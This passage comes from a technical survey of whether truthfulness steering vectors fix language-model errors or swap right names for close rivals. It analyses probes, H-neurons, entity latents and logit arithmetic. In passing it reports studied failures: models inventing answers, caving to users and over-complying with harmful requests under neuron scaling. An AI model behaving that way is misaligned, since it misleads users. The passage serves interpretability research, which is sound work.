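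If these gains reflect better recall, they are a counterexample to the Gemma result. CLUTRR doesn't test recall, since the story contains the information. MQuAKE comes closer, but it was designed to test edited knowledge, and Zhan and colleagues don't specify whether their prompts included any of the facts. Exact matching also favors short answers, so the scores could have risen just because steering made a wordy chat model more concise. Counting the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and reading a sample of each, would distinguish these explanations.

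Another of their experiments shows that steering can control which answer a model writes. Llama 3 8B answered questions alongside a passage that contradicted what it had memorized. On one question set, steering toward the memorized answer raised its frequency from 27% to 49%, and steering toward the passage's answer raised its frequency from 43% to 80%. But these vectors separate two sources, memory and the passage, and the researcher chooses which one to favor. A truthfulness vector has to favor the right answer even when nobody has specified which source contains it.

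Some scoring rules would miss substitutions even when the model writes its own answers. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) counts steering on TriviaQA as successful if it changes a wrong answer to the expected one. A method could score well under this rule while also making many right answers wrong.

Plain accuracy can also hide these failures. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors for behaviors other than truthfulness typically changed accuracy by less than 5% on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Gemma's loss of 5.8 points is fairly large by comparison, though the steering strength probably differed.

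### How far have others replicated the Gemma result?

Grouping the results by type of test resolves much of the apparent conflict between them:

| Type of test | Steering helped | Steering did harm or made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers about misconceptions | Zhan and colleagues, with REAL; Raj, in 7 of 8 cases | Zhan and colleagues, with ITI on 4 of 7 models |
| Ranking answers to trivia questions | *Steering When Necessary* | Dalili and colleagues, with some methods |
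| Writing answers about misconceptions | Zhan and colleagues, with REAL; Dalili and colleagues, in 28 of 32 cases | Zhan and colleagues, with ITI on Qwen; Raj |
| Writing answers about particular facts | Zhan and colleagues, on MQuAKE | Roy and colleagues; Vicentino; Nguyen's test of Gemma |
| Writing answers without recalling facts | Zhan and colleagues, on CLUTRR; Basu and colleagues, at high strength | Nwadike and colleagues; Basu and colleagues, with SAE latents |

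Most of the gains come from tests that supply the answers or ask about misconceptions. When a model has to recall a particular fact and write it down, the only clear gain is on MQuAKE, and that gain may partly reflect the format of the replies. Nguyen's results for Gemma fit this pattern.

Models other than Gemma therefore also show evidence of the broader failure to correct errors. It appears in models from 3 million to 27 billion parameters and with several ways of choosing what to steer. The evidence is uneven because the broadest result, no corrections in 42 settings, also most needs a check that the intervention worked. The failure isn't universal, since steering corrected some errors in the hazard study.

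Nobody has yet replicated the substitution pattern. None of these studies reports how many right answers turned into wrong names, how many into abstentions and how many into something else. They don't contradict the pattern either, because any of the written tests could include many substitutions that the published scores don't show. The closest evidence is Vicentino's ablation and ITI's effect on Qwen. In both cases the model made more false claims after the intervention, but we don't know how many of those claims replaced a right name with a related one.

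## Does a truth direction represent knowledge or confidence?

A truth direction comes from comparing a model's activations on right and wrong answers. This comparison shows that the activations differ, but not what the difference represents. Wrong answers tend to come from harder questions about less familiar people, and are often given with less confidence. A direction that separates the two groups could track any of these differences, so steering along it might change something other than whether answers are true.

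### Four things a probe might read

Suppose a model has answered "James Cameron" to the *Alien* question, and a probe on its activations gives a low value. The activations might contain information that favors the right answer, Scott, over Cameron. They might contain an estimate of how likely "James Cameron" is to be correct. They might reflect commitment, meaning how likely the model is to keep its answer, right or wrong. Or they might only reflect whether the model recognizes *Alien*, the entity in the question.

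These properties tend to go together, so a probe that reads any one of them will predict correctness better than chance. But steering should have a different effect in each case:

| What the direction tracks | Steering up after "James Cameron" | Steering down |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is correct | The answer becomes "Ridley Scott" | "Ridley Scott" becomes even less likely |
| How likely the chosen answer is to be correct | The name stays and the model sounds surer | The name stays and the model hedges |
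| Commitment to the chosen answer | The name stays and the model defends it | The model withdraws the name |
| Recognition of the entity asked about | The model is more likely to give some name, right or wrong | The model says it doesn't know the film |

Steering would correct the error only if the direction tracks the right answer. A confidence estimate that gives "James Cameron" a 20% chance of being correct may be accurate, but it doesn't identify Ridley Scott as the right answer.

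Steering up shouldn't cause a wrong-entity substitution in any of these cases if the vector changes only the property in question. If substitutions still happen, the vector must be having another effect, such as weakening the model's top answer enough for a close alternative to replace it.

One way to tell knowledge from confidence is to have the probe score an answer the model didn't choose. If the probe scores "Ridley Scott" above "James Cameron" when the model prefers Cameron, its score doesn't just reflect the model's preference. ITI comes closer to this test than most methods because Li and colleagues trained its probes on answers from TruthfulQA instead of the model's own. However, a probe could separate the true answers from the false ones by familiarity or tone instead of truth.

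### Steering a correctness direction

In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) tested whether a correctness direction affects which answer a model prefers. They gave LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, grade-school math problems with letters swapped to imitate typing errors. The typos lowered its accuracy from 56% to 37%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982.

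A probe on the activations at the answer's tokens ranked right answers above wrong ones with a score of 0.720, compared with 0.575 for the model's own confidence (0.5 is chance). Part of the probe's score probably reflects the difficulty of the question, since a probe given only the question scored 0.647.

Yadav and colleagues then steered along the probe's direction. If $u$ holds the probe's weights and $h$ is an activation, they added $\alpha d$ with $d=u/\lVert u\rVert^2$, so that

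$$u\cdot(h+\alpha d)=u\cdot h+\alpha.$$

One unit of steering therefore raises the probe's logit by exactly one. The experiment used strengths from −4 to 4 on 200 problems and measured how the probabilities of the model's original answer and the correct answer changed.

Steering toward "correct" made the given answer slightly less likely. Its log-probability fell by 0.0016 per unit of steering, about the same whether the answer was right (0.0014) or wrong (0.0017). Random directions of the same length raised it, but by much less. The log-probability of the correct answer barely changed (+0.0002 per unit, P = 0.60). P here is the share of random redraws of the test problems in which the effect was above zero (not a p-value), so 0.60 is close to chance.

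The direction thus specifically affected how strongly the model backed its answer, but it didn't favor the right one. When the model solved 100 problems from scratch under steering, its accuracy changed no more than with random directions. Roy and colleagues likewise failed to correct any errors in ordinary language models.

The effect was also tiny, lowering the probability of the given answer by about 0.6% at the highest strength. In the invented *Alien* example, Scott's logit is 0.5 higher than Cameron's, and reversing their order would take a shift roughly 80 times as large. The experiment therefore can't explain the substitutions in Gemma. It also involved calculation rather than recall. The same kind of probe improved the ranking of answers on TriviaQA, but Yadav and colleagues report steering only on the math problems.

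### Confidence and commitment

A model's stated confidence is often a better guide to what it will do next than to whether it is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well confidence predicted this decision and how well it predicted correctness:

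$$\Delta=\mathrm{score}_{\mathrm{decision}}-\mathrm{score}_{\mathrm{correctness}}.$$

The average difference was 0.16 for stated confidence. It was close to zero for confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer options in the four models that answered without reasoning first.

A positive difference could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, its rating would predict the decision perfectly, even if the rating were only a noisy estimate. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median score 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This inference depends on the option probabilities capturing most of the model's evidence about correctness, which is plausible here because they predicted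 correctness better than stated confidence did.

Kumaran found a similar split inside Gemma 4 31B. Right after the model answered, before it had been given any sign that it would have to decide, a probe predicted the decision with a score of 0.94. A probe for correctness scored only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01 (1 would mean the same direction).

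To test cause and effect, Kumaran built a steering vector from the answers with the highest and lowest stated confidence, and removed its overlap with a similar vector for the option probabilities. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often, as one would expect from a commitment direction. But the model had already given its answer, so this test couldn't show whether the vector would also have changed which name it gave.

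*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found a similar separation in three families of smaller models. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a confidence vector could lower its average stated confidence on TriviaQA from 48% to 18% or raise it to 88%.

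A truth vector may still affect confidence, because these right angles are between probe weights and most truthfulness steering uses a difference of means. When Miao and Ungar compared differences of means, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if it answered and rated in the same reply. In the second setup, the more they changed the stated confidence, the more accuracy fell.

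A simple model shows how a difference of means can pick up commitment. Suppose an activation contains a component $u$ whenever the answer is right and a component $v$ whenever the model would stand by its answer. The difference between the mean activations on right and wrong answers is then

$$u+(p_{\mathrm{right}}-p_{\mathrm{wrong}})\,v,$$

where $p_{\mathrm{right}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the model would stand by. In Kumaran's main tests of the four models without reasoning, these shares differed by 3 to 22 percentage points. That sounds small, but the commitment signal in Gemma 4 was much stronger than the correctness signal, so even a modest share of it could matter.

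These percentages don't apply to ITI's vectors, which Li and colleagues built from supplied answers. But any property more common among the true examples than the false ones still ends up in the vector. In TruthfulQA, one such property is caution, which fits Nguyen's view that the Gemma directions encode uncertainty.

### A probe on answers that stay wrong

Asking a model the same question twice is another way to separate truth from commitment. If the model repeats a wrong answer, the answer is still false, so a probe that measures truth should give about the same value both times. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on models' first answers, froze it, and applied it to their second answers.

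On 81 TriviaQA items that Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly both times, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.32 when Tran tested the probe on questions left out of its training. The estimate also rose when the model adopted a right answer that the user had supplied, and fell when the user persuaded the model to abandon a right answer. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not the truth.

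On questions left out of training, Llama-3-8B also showed this pattern, but the probe's score fell in Mistral-7B and Phi-4, hardly changed in Qwen2-7B and gave mixed results in Qwen2.5-14B. Tran didn't steer any models, so it is unknown whether the direction affects which answer Qwen keeps.

Even Qwen2.5-7B often abstained on answers it had kept, when Tran gave it that option. It abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, where the probe score had risen, and on 62% of the answers that had stayed right. Kumaran's notion of commitment concerns willingness to show an answer to a user, and by that standard Qwen wasn't committed to most of these answers. A vector that makes a model keep its answers might therefore not reduce hedging, and a vector that reduces hedging might not make the model keep its answers.

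### Recognizing the entity in the question

A model may also get a question wrong because it knows little about the person or film in it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, the researchers had Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each SAE latent $j$, they calculated a separation score,

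$$s_j=f_j^{\mathrm{known}}-f_j^{\mathrm{unknown}},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of entities on which the latent was active. They then picked the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so that it would work for all of them. Reversing the subtraction gave a latent for unknown entities. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan", and the unknown-entity latent is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

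Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown entities, and strengthening the known-entity latent made it invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. These results make sense because neither latent encodes what the answer is.

Entity recognition may also affect recall. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made later attention heads attend less to the entity's name, even when the entity was familiar. The affected heads included some that copy facts to the answer position.

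The same study found a different latent in an earlier Gemma model that predicted, before an answer began, whether the answer would be wrong, with a score of 0.73. This latent is active on text about unknown or undisclosed things, and it is closer to an estimate of correctness than to recognition.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) retested the entity latents in Gemma 2 2B. The original kind of steering raised abstentions from 132 to 316 out of 400 questions about unknown entities. The original scoring method, which searched for typical refusal phrases, would have counted 369 abstentions, so the published effect was real but somewhat inflated.

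However, this steering pushed the latent to about 118, while its highest natural value on a second set of 400 questions was 31.7. On that second set, Che and Li changed the latent only at the last token of the entity's name. Setting it to 15.5, a high but natural value, raised abstentions only from 148 to 154, which could easily be chance. Setting it to about 117 raised them to 196. So the latent can make the model abstain, but mostly at values that don't occur naturally.

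Their test of the known-entity latent is more relevant to wrong names. They asked 500 questions twice, once with a familiar name such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and once with a rare one such as "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the familiar name. Copying the latent's value from the familiar version into the rare one lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while copying the whole activation raised it by 10.6. The information the model needed to recall the answer was therefore in the activation but not in the known-entity latent.

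A single latent may be too narrow. Che and Li also built directions from the difference between the mean activations on known and unknown entities, which is how most truth directions are made. For a question about a known entity, they set the activation's value along this direction to that of an unknown entity. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reproduced 89% of the normal difference in abstention, but the reverse change removed only 7% of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. A difference-of-means direction can therefore affect abstention at natural strengths, though its effect varies between models. These tests didn't measure whether the model named the right entity.

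### Neurons that predict errors

The H-neurons with which Nguyen's project began raise the same question at the level of single neurons. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 1,000 TriviaQA questions that a model always got right with 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron $j$ in a perceptron layer, they measured its share of the layer's output,

$$\frac{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

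where $h$ is the output of the layer and $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. They then trained a classifier that sets most of its weights to zero. In all six models, fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict errors. In Gemma 3 4B, the chosen neurons identified 76.9% of answers correctly as right or wrong, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons.

To learn what these neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give in when a user disagreed and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user even when that means being untruthful. On this view, a model makes up an answer because the user asked for one.

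Over-compliance is closest to commitment, since it concerns whether the model answers, not which answer is right. Suppressing the neurons should therefore produce more admissions of ignorance without increasing the number of correct names. The evidence isn't entirely consistent. In Gemma 3 4B, agreement with users first rose and then fell as the neurons became more active. Gao and colleagues also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination.

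In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B, the model in Nguyen's tests, and on a medical version of it. Nine neurons predicted errors on TriviaQA with a score of 0.811, so the detection result replicated. But switching them off lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so about 1 point of the 2.4-point loss was specific to the chosen neurons.

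A loss of accuracy is evidence against the idea that these neurons simply cause errors, but not against over-compliance, because a less compliant model would also withhold some correct guesses. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong and report only total accuracy, so the lost correct answers could have become abstentions, wrong names or a mixture.

Of the 22 neurons selected across three question sets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection. A second classifier, which spreads its weight over correlated neurons instead of choosing among them, had at most a quarter of the selected neurons among its top-ranked ones. Switching off nine neurons probably leaves many others with much the same information, which may be why it had so little effect.

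### If the model does encode the right answer

Work by Orgad and colleagues supports the view that a truth direction represents knowledge. According to Tran's summary, they found that a model may encode the correct answer while it writes a wrong one. This fits the recoverable errors that Rana found, in which the right answer was often the closest or second-closest candidate inside the model. If steering could draw on this information, it could change "James Cameron" to "Ridley Scott" without anyone supplying the answer.

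Orgad and colleagues also found that the signal generalizes poorly from one dataset to another, so a direction learned on TruthfulQA may not work on trivia. They found that the signal is concentrated in the tokens of the answer, by which point the model has already begun to write a name. In Kumaran's test of Gemma 4, the correctness probe scored 0.66 after the answer but only 0.53 before it. The latent that predicted errors in the earlier Gemma model shows that some information can be available sooner, but the latent may only reflect how hard the question is.

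A signal that arrives with the answer can still help compare complete answers. If a probe gives "James Cameron" 0.2 and "Ridley Scott" 0.7, a program can choose Scott, even though neither number alone identifies the director. But the model must first produce both names. Sampling more answers is a strong alternative. In Yadav and colleagues' tests, checking an answer against ten further samples separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.842, well above their probe's score.

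Steering has to act earlier, while Scott and Cameron are both still candidates within a single activation. Adding a general "correct" vector then helps only if later layers pass the boost on to Scott and not to Cameron. They might do so if the model had already marked Scott as the true answer in a way common to all questions. These experiments have not revealed such a mark, and in the most direct test, on math problems, the correct answer got no boost.

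## How can one added vector change which entity is named?

A steering vector can change whether a model names Ridley Scott or James Cameron by raising one name's logit more than the other's, even if the vector contains no information about either man.

### How steering shifts the logits

The effect is easiest to derive if steering happens at the end of the network, just before the model computes its logits. Let $h$ be the final activation and $w_i$ the output vector of candidate $i$, meaning the weights that turn an activation into a score for that candidate's first token. The candidate's logit is $z_i=w_i\cdot h$. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes it to

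$$z_i'=w_i\cdot(h+\alpha v)=z_i+\alpha\,w_i\cdot v.$$

The gap between the right answer $a$ and a rival $b$ becomes

$$z_a'-z_b'=(z_a-z_b)+\alpha\,(w_a-w_b)\cdot v.$$

Only the first term depends on the question, so the second is the same for *Alien*, which Scott directed, and *Aliens*, which Cameron directed. A vector that favors Scott over Cameron helps with the *Alien* question but works against the right answer to the *Aliens* question. No fixed vector can favor the right director on both by this route.

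Averaging over many examples doesn't remove this problem. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. They built $v$ as the mean activation over a set $P$ of $q$ positive texts minus the mean over a set $N$ of $q$ negative ones, and defined the log-odds of a token $t$ as

$$M(t)=\frac1q\log\frac{\prod_{i\in P}p(t\mid c_i)}{\prod_{i\in N}p(t\mid c_i)}.$$

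$M(t)$ measures how much more likely the token $t$ was after the positive texts than after the negative ones. Steering therefore multiplies the token's probability on any new question by $e^{\alpha M(t)}$, before the model rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the examples were about watermelon seeds and broken mirrors, the difference between $M$ for "Ridley" and $M$ for "James" may be mostly accidental.

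A vector can reliably replace one particular answer with another if it is computed from those two answers. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors that switch a model from one software tool to another, each computed as the difference between the mean activations for the two tools. These vectors aligned with $w_b-w_a$, the difference between the tools' output vectors, at least 4.3 times as strongly as random vectors typically did. A truthfulness vector is not computed from such a pair of answers.

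### A worked example

Suppose A is the right answer, B is a close neighbor and C is a more distant name. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities are calculated over these three tokens only.

| Candidate | $w\cdot v$ | Logit, unsteered | Probability | Logit at α = 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.1 | 5.0 | 58% | 5.3 | 44% |
| B (close) | 0.3 | 4.6 | 39% | 5.5 | 53% |
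| C (distant) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3% | 2.6 | 3% |

Steering raises all three logits, including the right answer's, but it raises B's the most. A's lead over B starts at 0.4 and shrinks by 0.2 for each unit of $\alpha$, so B overtakes A at $\alpha=2$. C also gains on A, but would overtake it only at $\alpha=30$.

The example can also include a fourth candidate, the first token of "I don't know", with $w\cdot v=0.9$. If its logit starts at 3.0, it reaches 5.7 at $\alpha=3$ and the model abstains. If it starts at 1.0, it reaches only 3.7 and the model still answers B. The same vector at the same strength can therefore cause either an abstention or a wrong-entity substitution, depending on the starting logit.

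The steering strength $\alpha$ matters too. If "I don't know" starts with a logit of 3.0, B is the top answer only between $\alpha=2$ and about 2.7, after which "I don't know" becomes the top answer. If it starts at 1.0, B stays on top until $\alpha=6$. This difference could help explain why ITI mostly made Gemma hedge on SimpleQA but change names on TriviaQA. "I don't know" probably starts with a higher logit when the question is obscure or the prompt leaves room for an explanation. Checking this would require Gemma's logits on both sets of questions.

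In the second case, B's probability rises to about 50% just below $\alpha=4$, then falls as "I don't know" becomes more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens' probabilities rise and fall this way in their simplified model, and they also observed the pattern in real language models. A moderate increase in steering strength can therefore change the type of error as well as the number.

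They also prove that weak steering always makes their simplified model's predictions slightly worse on average. The damage grows with $\alpha^2$ and with the variance of $M$ among the likely next tokens. A vector that raised every likely token equally would do no harm because it would have no effect. The proof assumes that the model's predictions are perfect before steering, so it doesn't rule out gains in a real model, which has errors to correct.

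### What later layers and normalization add

In practice, researchers usually steer earlier in the network, and the remaining layers process the altered activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the resulting logits as

$$y(\alpha)=\mathrm{LN}\bigl(h+\alpha v+R(\alpha)\bigr)W^{\top},$$

where $h$ is now the residual stream at the steered layer, $R(\alpha)$ is what the later layers add, LN is a normalization step and $W$ contains the output vectors of all tokens.

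Normalization rescales the final vector to a standard length. This divides all the logits by the same number, so it can widen or narrow the gaps between candidates but can't reverse their order. It also limits what very strong steering can do. As $\alpha$ grows, the steering vector makes up more of the fixed-length total, and the question contributes less. In the limit, the logits are the same for every prompt. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* when they steered Gemma 2 2B too strongly and it repeated "Paris Paris Paris".

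The later layers can reverse the order of two candidates. According to *Don't Lose Focus*, a change to the residual stream alters what later attention heads attend to, what they copy and what the perceptrons compute. For example, steering might make later heads copy less information from the word *Alien*. This would lower both directors' scores, but it might lower Scott's more. Because this effect depends on the question, it is the only way a fixed vector could favor Scott for *Alien* and Cameron for *Aliens*.

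It isn't clear how much of the total effect depends on the question. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared steering at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The average change in the final layer was similar wherever the vector was added, except at the last layer. This suggests the derivation still roughly works if $v$ stands for the average change that reaches the end of the network. But an average hides variation between questions, and these vectors were trained to improve reasoning, not truthfulness. Calculations of this kind are also less accurate for strong interventions. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that linear predictions in Gemma 2 2B worked well for small changes to neurons but overestimated the effect of large ones.

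### Evidence that steering can act as a constant push

In some experiments, steering has done little more than add a constant to certain logits. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2 1B logic problems in which one statement either follows from another or contradicts it. The unsteered model never identified a contradiction. Adding a vector at layer 13 of 16 appeared to correct this completely.

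However, the same vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on problems the model had handled well, because it made the model label 298 of 500 valid inferences as contradictions. On three other sets of problems, adding a fixed number to the label's logit without steering gave the same accuracy as steering. Steering only the final label had the full effect, while steering only the reasoning before it had none, which also supports this account.

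The paper is unclear about weaker steering. It says that no strength restored the missing ability without harming the existing one, but its results table shows perfect accuracy at lower strengths. The constant-push account also fits early layers less well. At layer 2, steering raised accuracy by only 15 points and caused 3,465 unwanted changes.

Nguyen found a similar bias in Gemma 3 4B. *Week 3* describes an experiment in which weakening the model's refusal direction raised the share of multiple-choice answers that were "B" from 26.6% to 58.1% and lowered the share that were "C" from 24.5% to 6.9%. Every reply was still readable, so the intervention had changed which letter the model preferred, regardless of the question. Steering with the truth direction didn't cause this bias at its best strength, where accuracy rose for all four letters, by 0.4 to 11 points.

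The derivation also predicts that steering will mostly affect questions where two answers are close. Nguyen's tests of the H-neurons on FaithEval fit this prediction. *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* reports that 862 of 1,000 questions kept the same result at every strength, and the other 138 accounted for the whole effect. Question length and the number of options didn't predict which questions would change. The gap between the top two logits might predict this, but Nguyen doesn't report it.

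### Would any disturbance do the same?

Random damage would also cause a net loss, and a simple model gives its rough size. Suppose that a model's top answer leads $k$ equally close rivals, and a disturbance shifts their logits at random. Let $r$ be the probability that one of the rivals overtakes it. If the top answer is right, any change is a loss. If the top answer is wrong and the right one is among the rivals, only one in $k$ changes is a repair:

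$$P(\text{loss})=r,\qquad P(\text{repair})=\frac{r}{k}.$$

With three close rivals, a right answer is three times as likely to be lost as a wrong one is to be repaired. If the right answer isn't among the close rivals, a repair is even less likely. This imbalance is large enough to match Gemma's results on TriviaQA, where the harm rate was roughly 1.3 times the repair rate if the unsteered accuracy was 71%, and roughly 3 times if it was 50%. Random damage would also produce near-miss entities, since those are the names with the highest logits after the right one. The net loss and the closeness of the wrong names are therefore compatible with both explanations.

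There are reasons to doubt that just any disturbance would be strong enough. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$. That is 0.02 for Gemma 2 2B, so a random vector should barely change the gap between two names directly. In practice, random interventions have usually been weak:

- Random vectors of the same length had no effect on the logic problems that Yuan and Vlachos used.
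- Galeone and colleagues found a vector that changed how Gemma 2 2B formatted its output every time, while none of 100 random vectors did.
- In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of methods for removing knowledge from models, a truth vector consistently raised TruthfulQA scores. Random vectors raised them by at most 2 points.

None of these experiments counted how often the model named a different entity, though. A disturbance too weak to change a model's formatting could still reverse the ranking of two names whose logits are almost equal.

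Three tests on the same TriviaQA questions would help separate the explanations:

| Test | Result if the truth direction matters | Result if any disturbance would do |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with random vectors of equal size | Far fewer flips, or a different mix of errors | Similar numbers of losses, repairs and substitutions |
| Compare questions with equal gaps between the top two answers | The truth vector flips more answers than random vectors do, or different ones | Flips depend only on the gap and the number of close rivals |
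| Track the logits of the right name and its rivals | The right names lose ground on average, and gain it when α is negative | The gaps change in no consistent direction, or shrink for both signs of α |

In the first test, "equal size" has to mean equal length. ITI multiplies $\alpha$ by the spread of the head's activations along the direction, so a random direction with the same $\alpha$ would usually give a push of a different length. A vector built from shuffled labels isn't a safe substitute for a random one. When Yuan and Vlachos tried one, it also flipped all the answers to contradiction problems, because it still pointed along the axis that separates the two labels.

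Both runs should also use greedy decoding. *Progress — March 16–25* reports that when Nguyen scaled the H-neurons and generated replies to 500 harmful requests with random sampling, compliance rose by only 3 points, but the verdict changed on 111 requests. That means about 63 changed in one direction and 48 in the other, and some would probably have changed without any intervention.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) provides a measure that can be used for the second test. It converts the difference $m$ between the log-likelihoods of the correct and the wrong answer to a TriviaQA question into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-m})$. A gap of 0.4, as in the worked example, gives about 60%. Matching matters because models' confidence is often lower for their wrong answers, so a disturbance would change those answers more often, though mostly into other wrong answers.

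The third test requires a list of rival answers for each question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used GPT-4o to write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 TriviaQA questions: one close to the right answer, one on the same topic but clearly wrong, and one unrelated. Tracking all three would show whether steering favors close answers or raises all wrong answers alike, in which case the close ones overtake the right answer only because their logits started nearer to its logit. Comparing answer logits for each prompt with and without steering is routine, as in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

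### Why good detection doesn't ensure control

A probe can detect errors if right and wrong answers have different values of $v\cdot h$, but the effect of steering on each candidate depends on $w_i\cdot v$. A probe using a direction perpendicular to every output vector could therefore detect errors perfectly, even though adding that direction would have no direct effect on the answer.

In a June 2026 paper, Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two groups perfectly, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

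Galeone and colleagues then compared a detection direction with a direction that makes the model refuse. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.12, so a push along the detection direction has a component toward refusal only 12% as long as the push itself. A second detection direction, built from differences in activations, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Steering along it made the model refuse less and invent more.

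The first cosine is probably weaker evidence of a separation than it seems. Galeone and colleagues built both the detection and refusal directions from the output vectors of hand-picked words, and the two word lists overlap. "I" counts positively in both and "The" negatively in both, while "It" counts positively for detection and negatively for refusal. If all the words' output vectors were perpendicular and equally long, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The overlaps may also explain why the cosine was similar in four models, at 0.12 to 0.20. The −0.06 is better evidence of a separation because only one of its two directions comes from a word list.

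The paper acknowledges that the angle doesn't predict whether steering will work. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20, and without steering it refused all questions about invented entities. For output format, one vector both detected and controlled the behavior, but a detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to that vector.

Steering with the detection direction turned 15 degrees toward refusal raised refusals from 13% without steering to 60% on a harder set of questions with false premises. It caused one mistaken refusal on 55 real questions. This test did not compare the rotated vector with the original. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, the two vectors were almost equal, at 90% and 85%.

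Steering a model to refuse is also simpler than steering it to the right name, because the same few opening words work for every question. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and control in reasoning tasks. A probe detected wrong solutions with a score of 0.787, but subtracting the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most 4% and, at high strength, lowered it by 6% in a 3-billion-parameter model.

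The Gemma project compared two detectors in the same model. SAE latents detected errors with a score of 0.848 and the H-neurons with 0.843, according to *A broader thesis, built from three anchors, inside one Gemma case study*. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Nguyen then scaled each set and measured how much more often Gemma followed a misleading passage on FaithEval:

| What Nguyen scaled | Change per unit of scaling, percentage points |
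|---|---|
| 38 H-neurons | 2.09 |
| SAE latents, replacing the whole activation | 0.16 |
| SAE latents, adding only the change | 0.12 |
| 38 random neurons (average of eight sets) | 0.02 |

One SAE version replaces the whole activation. Because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, this introduces errors that might mask the effect of steering. The other version adds only the change made by steering, which cancels those errors, but steering still had almost no effect.

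The comparison doesn't show why the latents failed. One unit of scaling may change the residual stream less for the latents than for the neurons, and Nguyen's reports don't include a comparison of the two changes. Later layers may also dampen the change, as earlier work cited in *finding features in transformers contrastive directions* found for SAE directions. Roy and colleagues acknowledge similar uncertainty about their failed corrections.

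The detection scores have a weakness too, because part of the detector's accuracy may come from reply length, which doesn't indicate which name is right. When Nguyen measured the H-neurons over whole replies, 36 of the 38 tracked the length of the reply more strongly than its truth. The steering result doesn't share this weakness, because the FaithEval score depends on which option the model chooses, not on reply length. But that score measures how readily the model follows a passage, so it doesn't show whether scaling either set would change the names that Gemma recalls from memory.

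## What could stop steering from naming the wrong entity?

A fixed steering vector contains no information about which name is right, so a remedy has to add some. Researchers have tried four kinds, listed here from the least added information to the most.

| Remedy | What it adds | Could it find the right name? |
|---|---|---|
| Steer only when an error is likely | An estimate of whether the answer is wrong | No, but it can leave right answers alone |
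| Choose a direction for each question | The model's activations on that question | Only if they already encode the right name |
| Intervene on the entity itself | The identity of one entity | Only if someone supplies the right entity |
| Detect an error, then abstain, retract or search | A second attempt or an outside source | Sometimes |

### Steering only when an error is likely

*Steering When Necessary* introduces FASB (Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking), which lets the model write normally until probes detect a problem. It works as follows:

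1. As in ITI, train a probe on each attention head and keep the most accurate heads, here 24. Use each probe's weights as that head's steering vector.
2. While the model writes, average the probes' estimates that the answer is going wrong. Call this average $p$.
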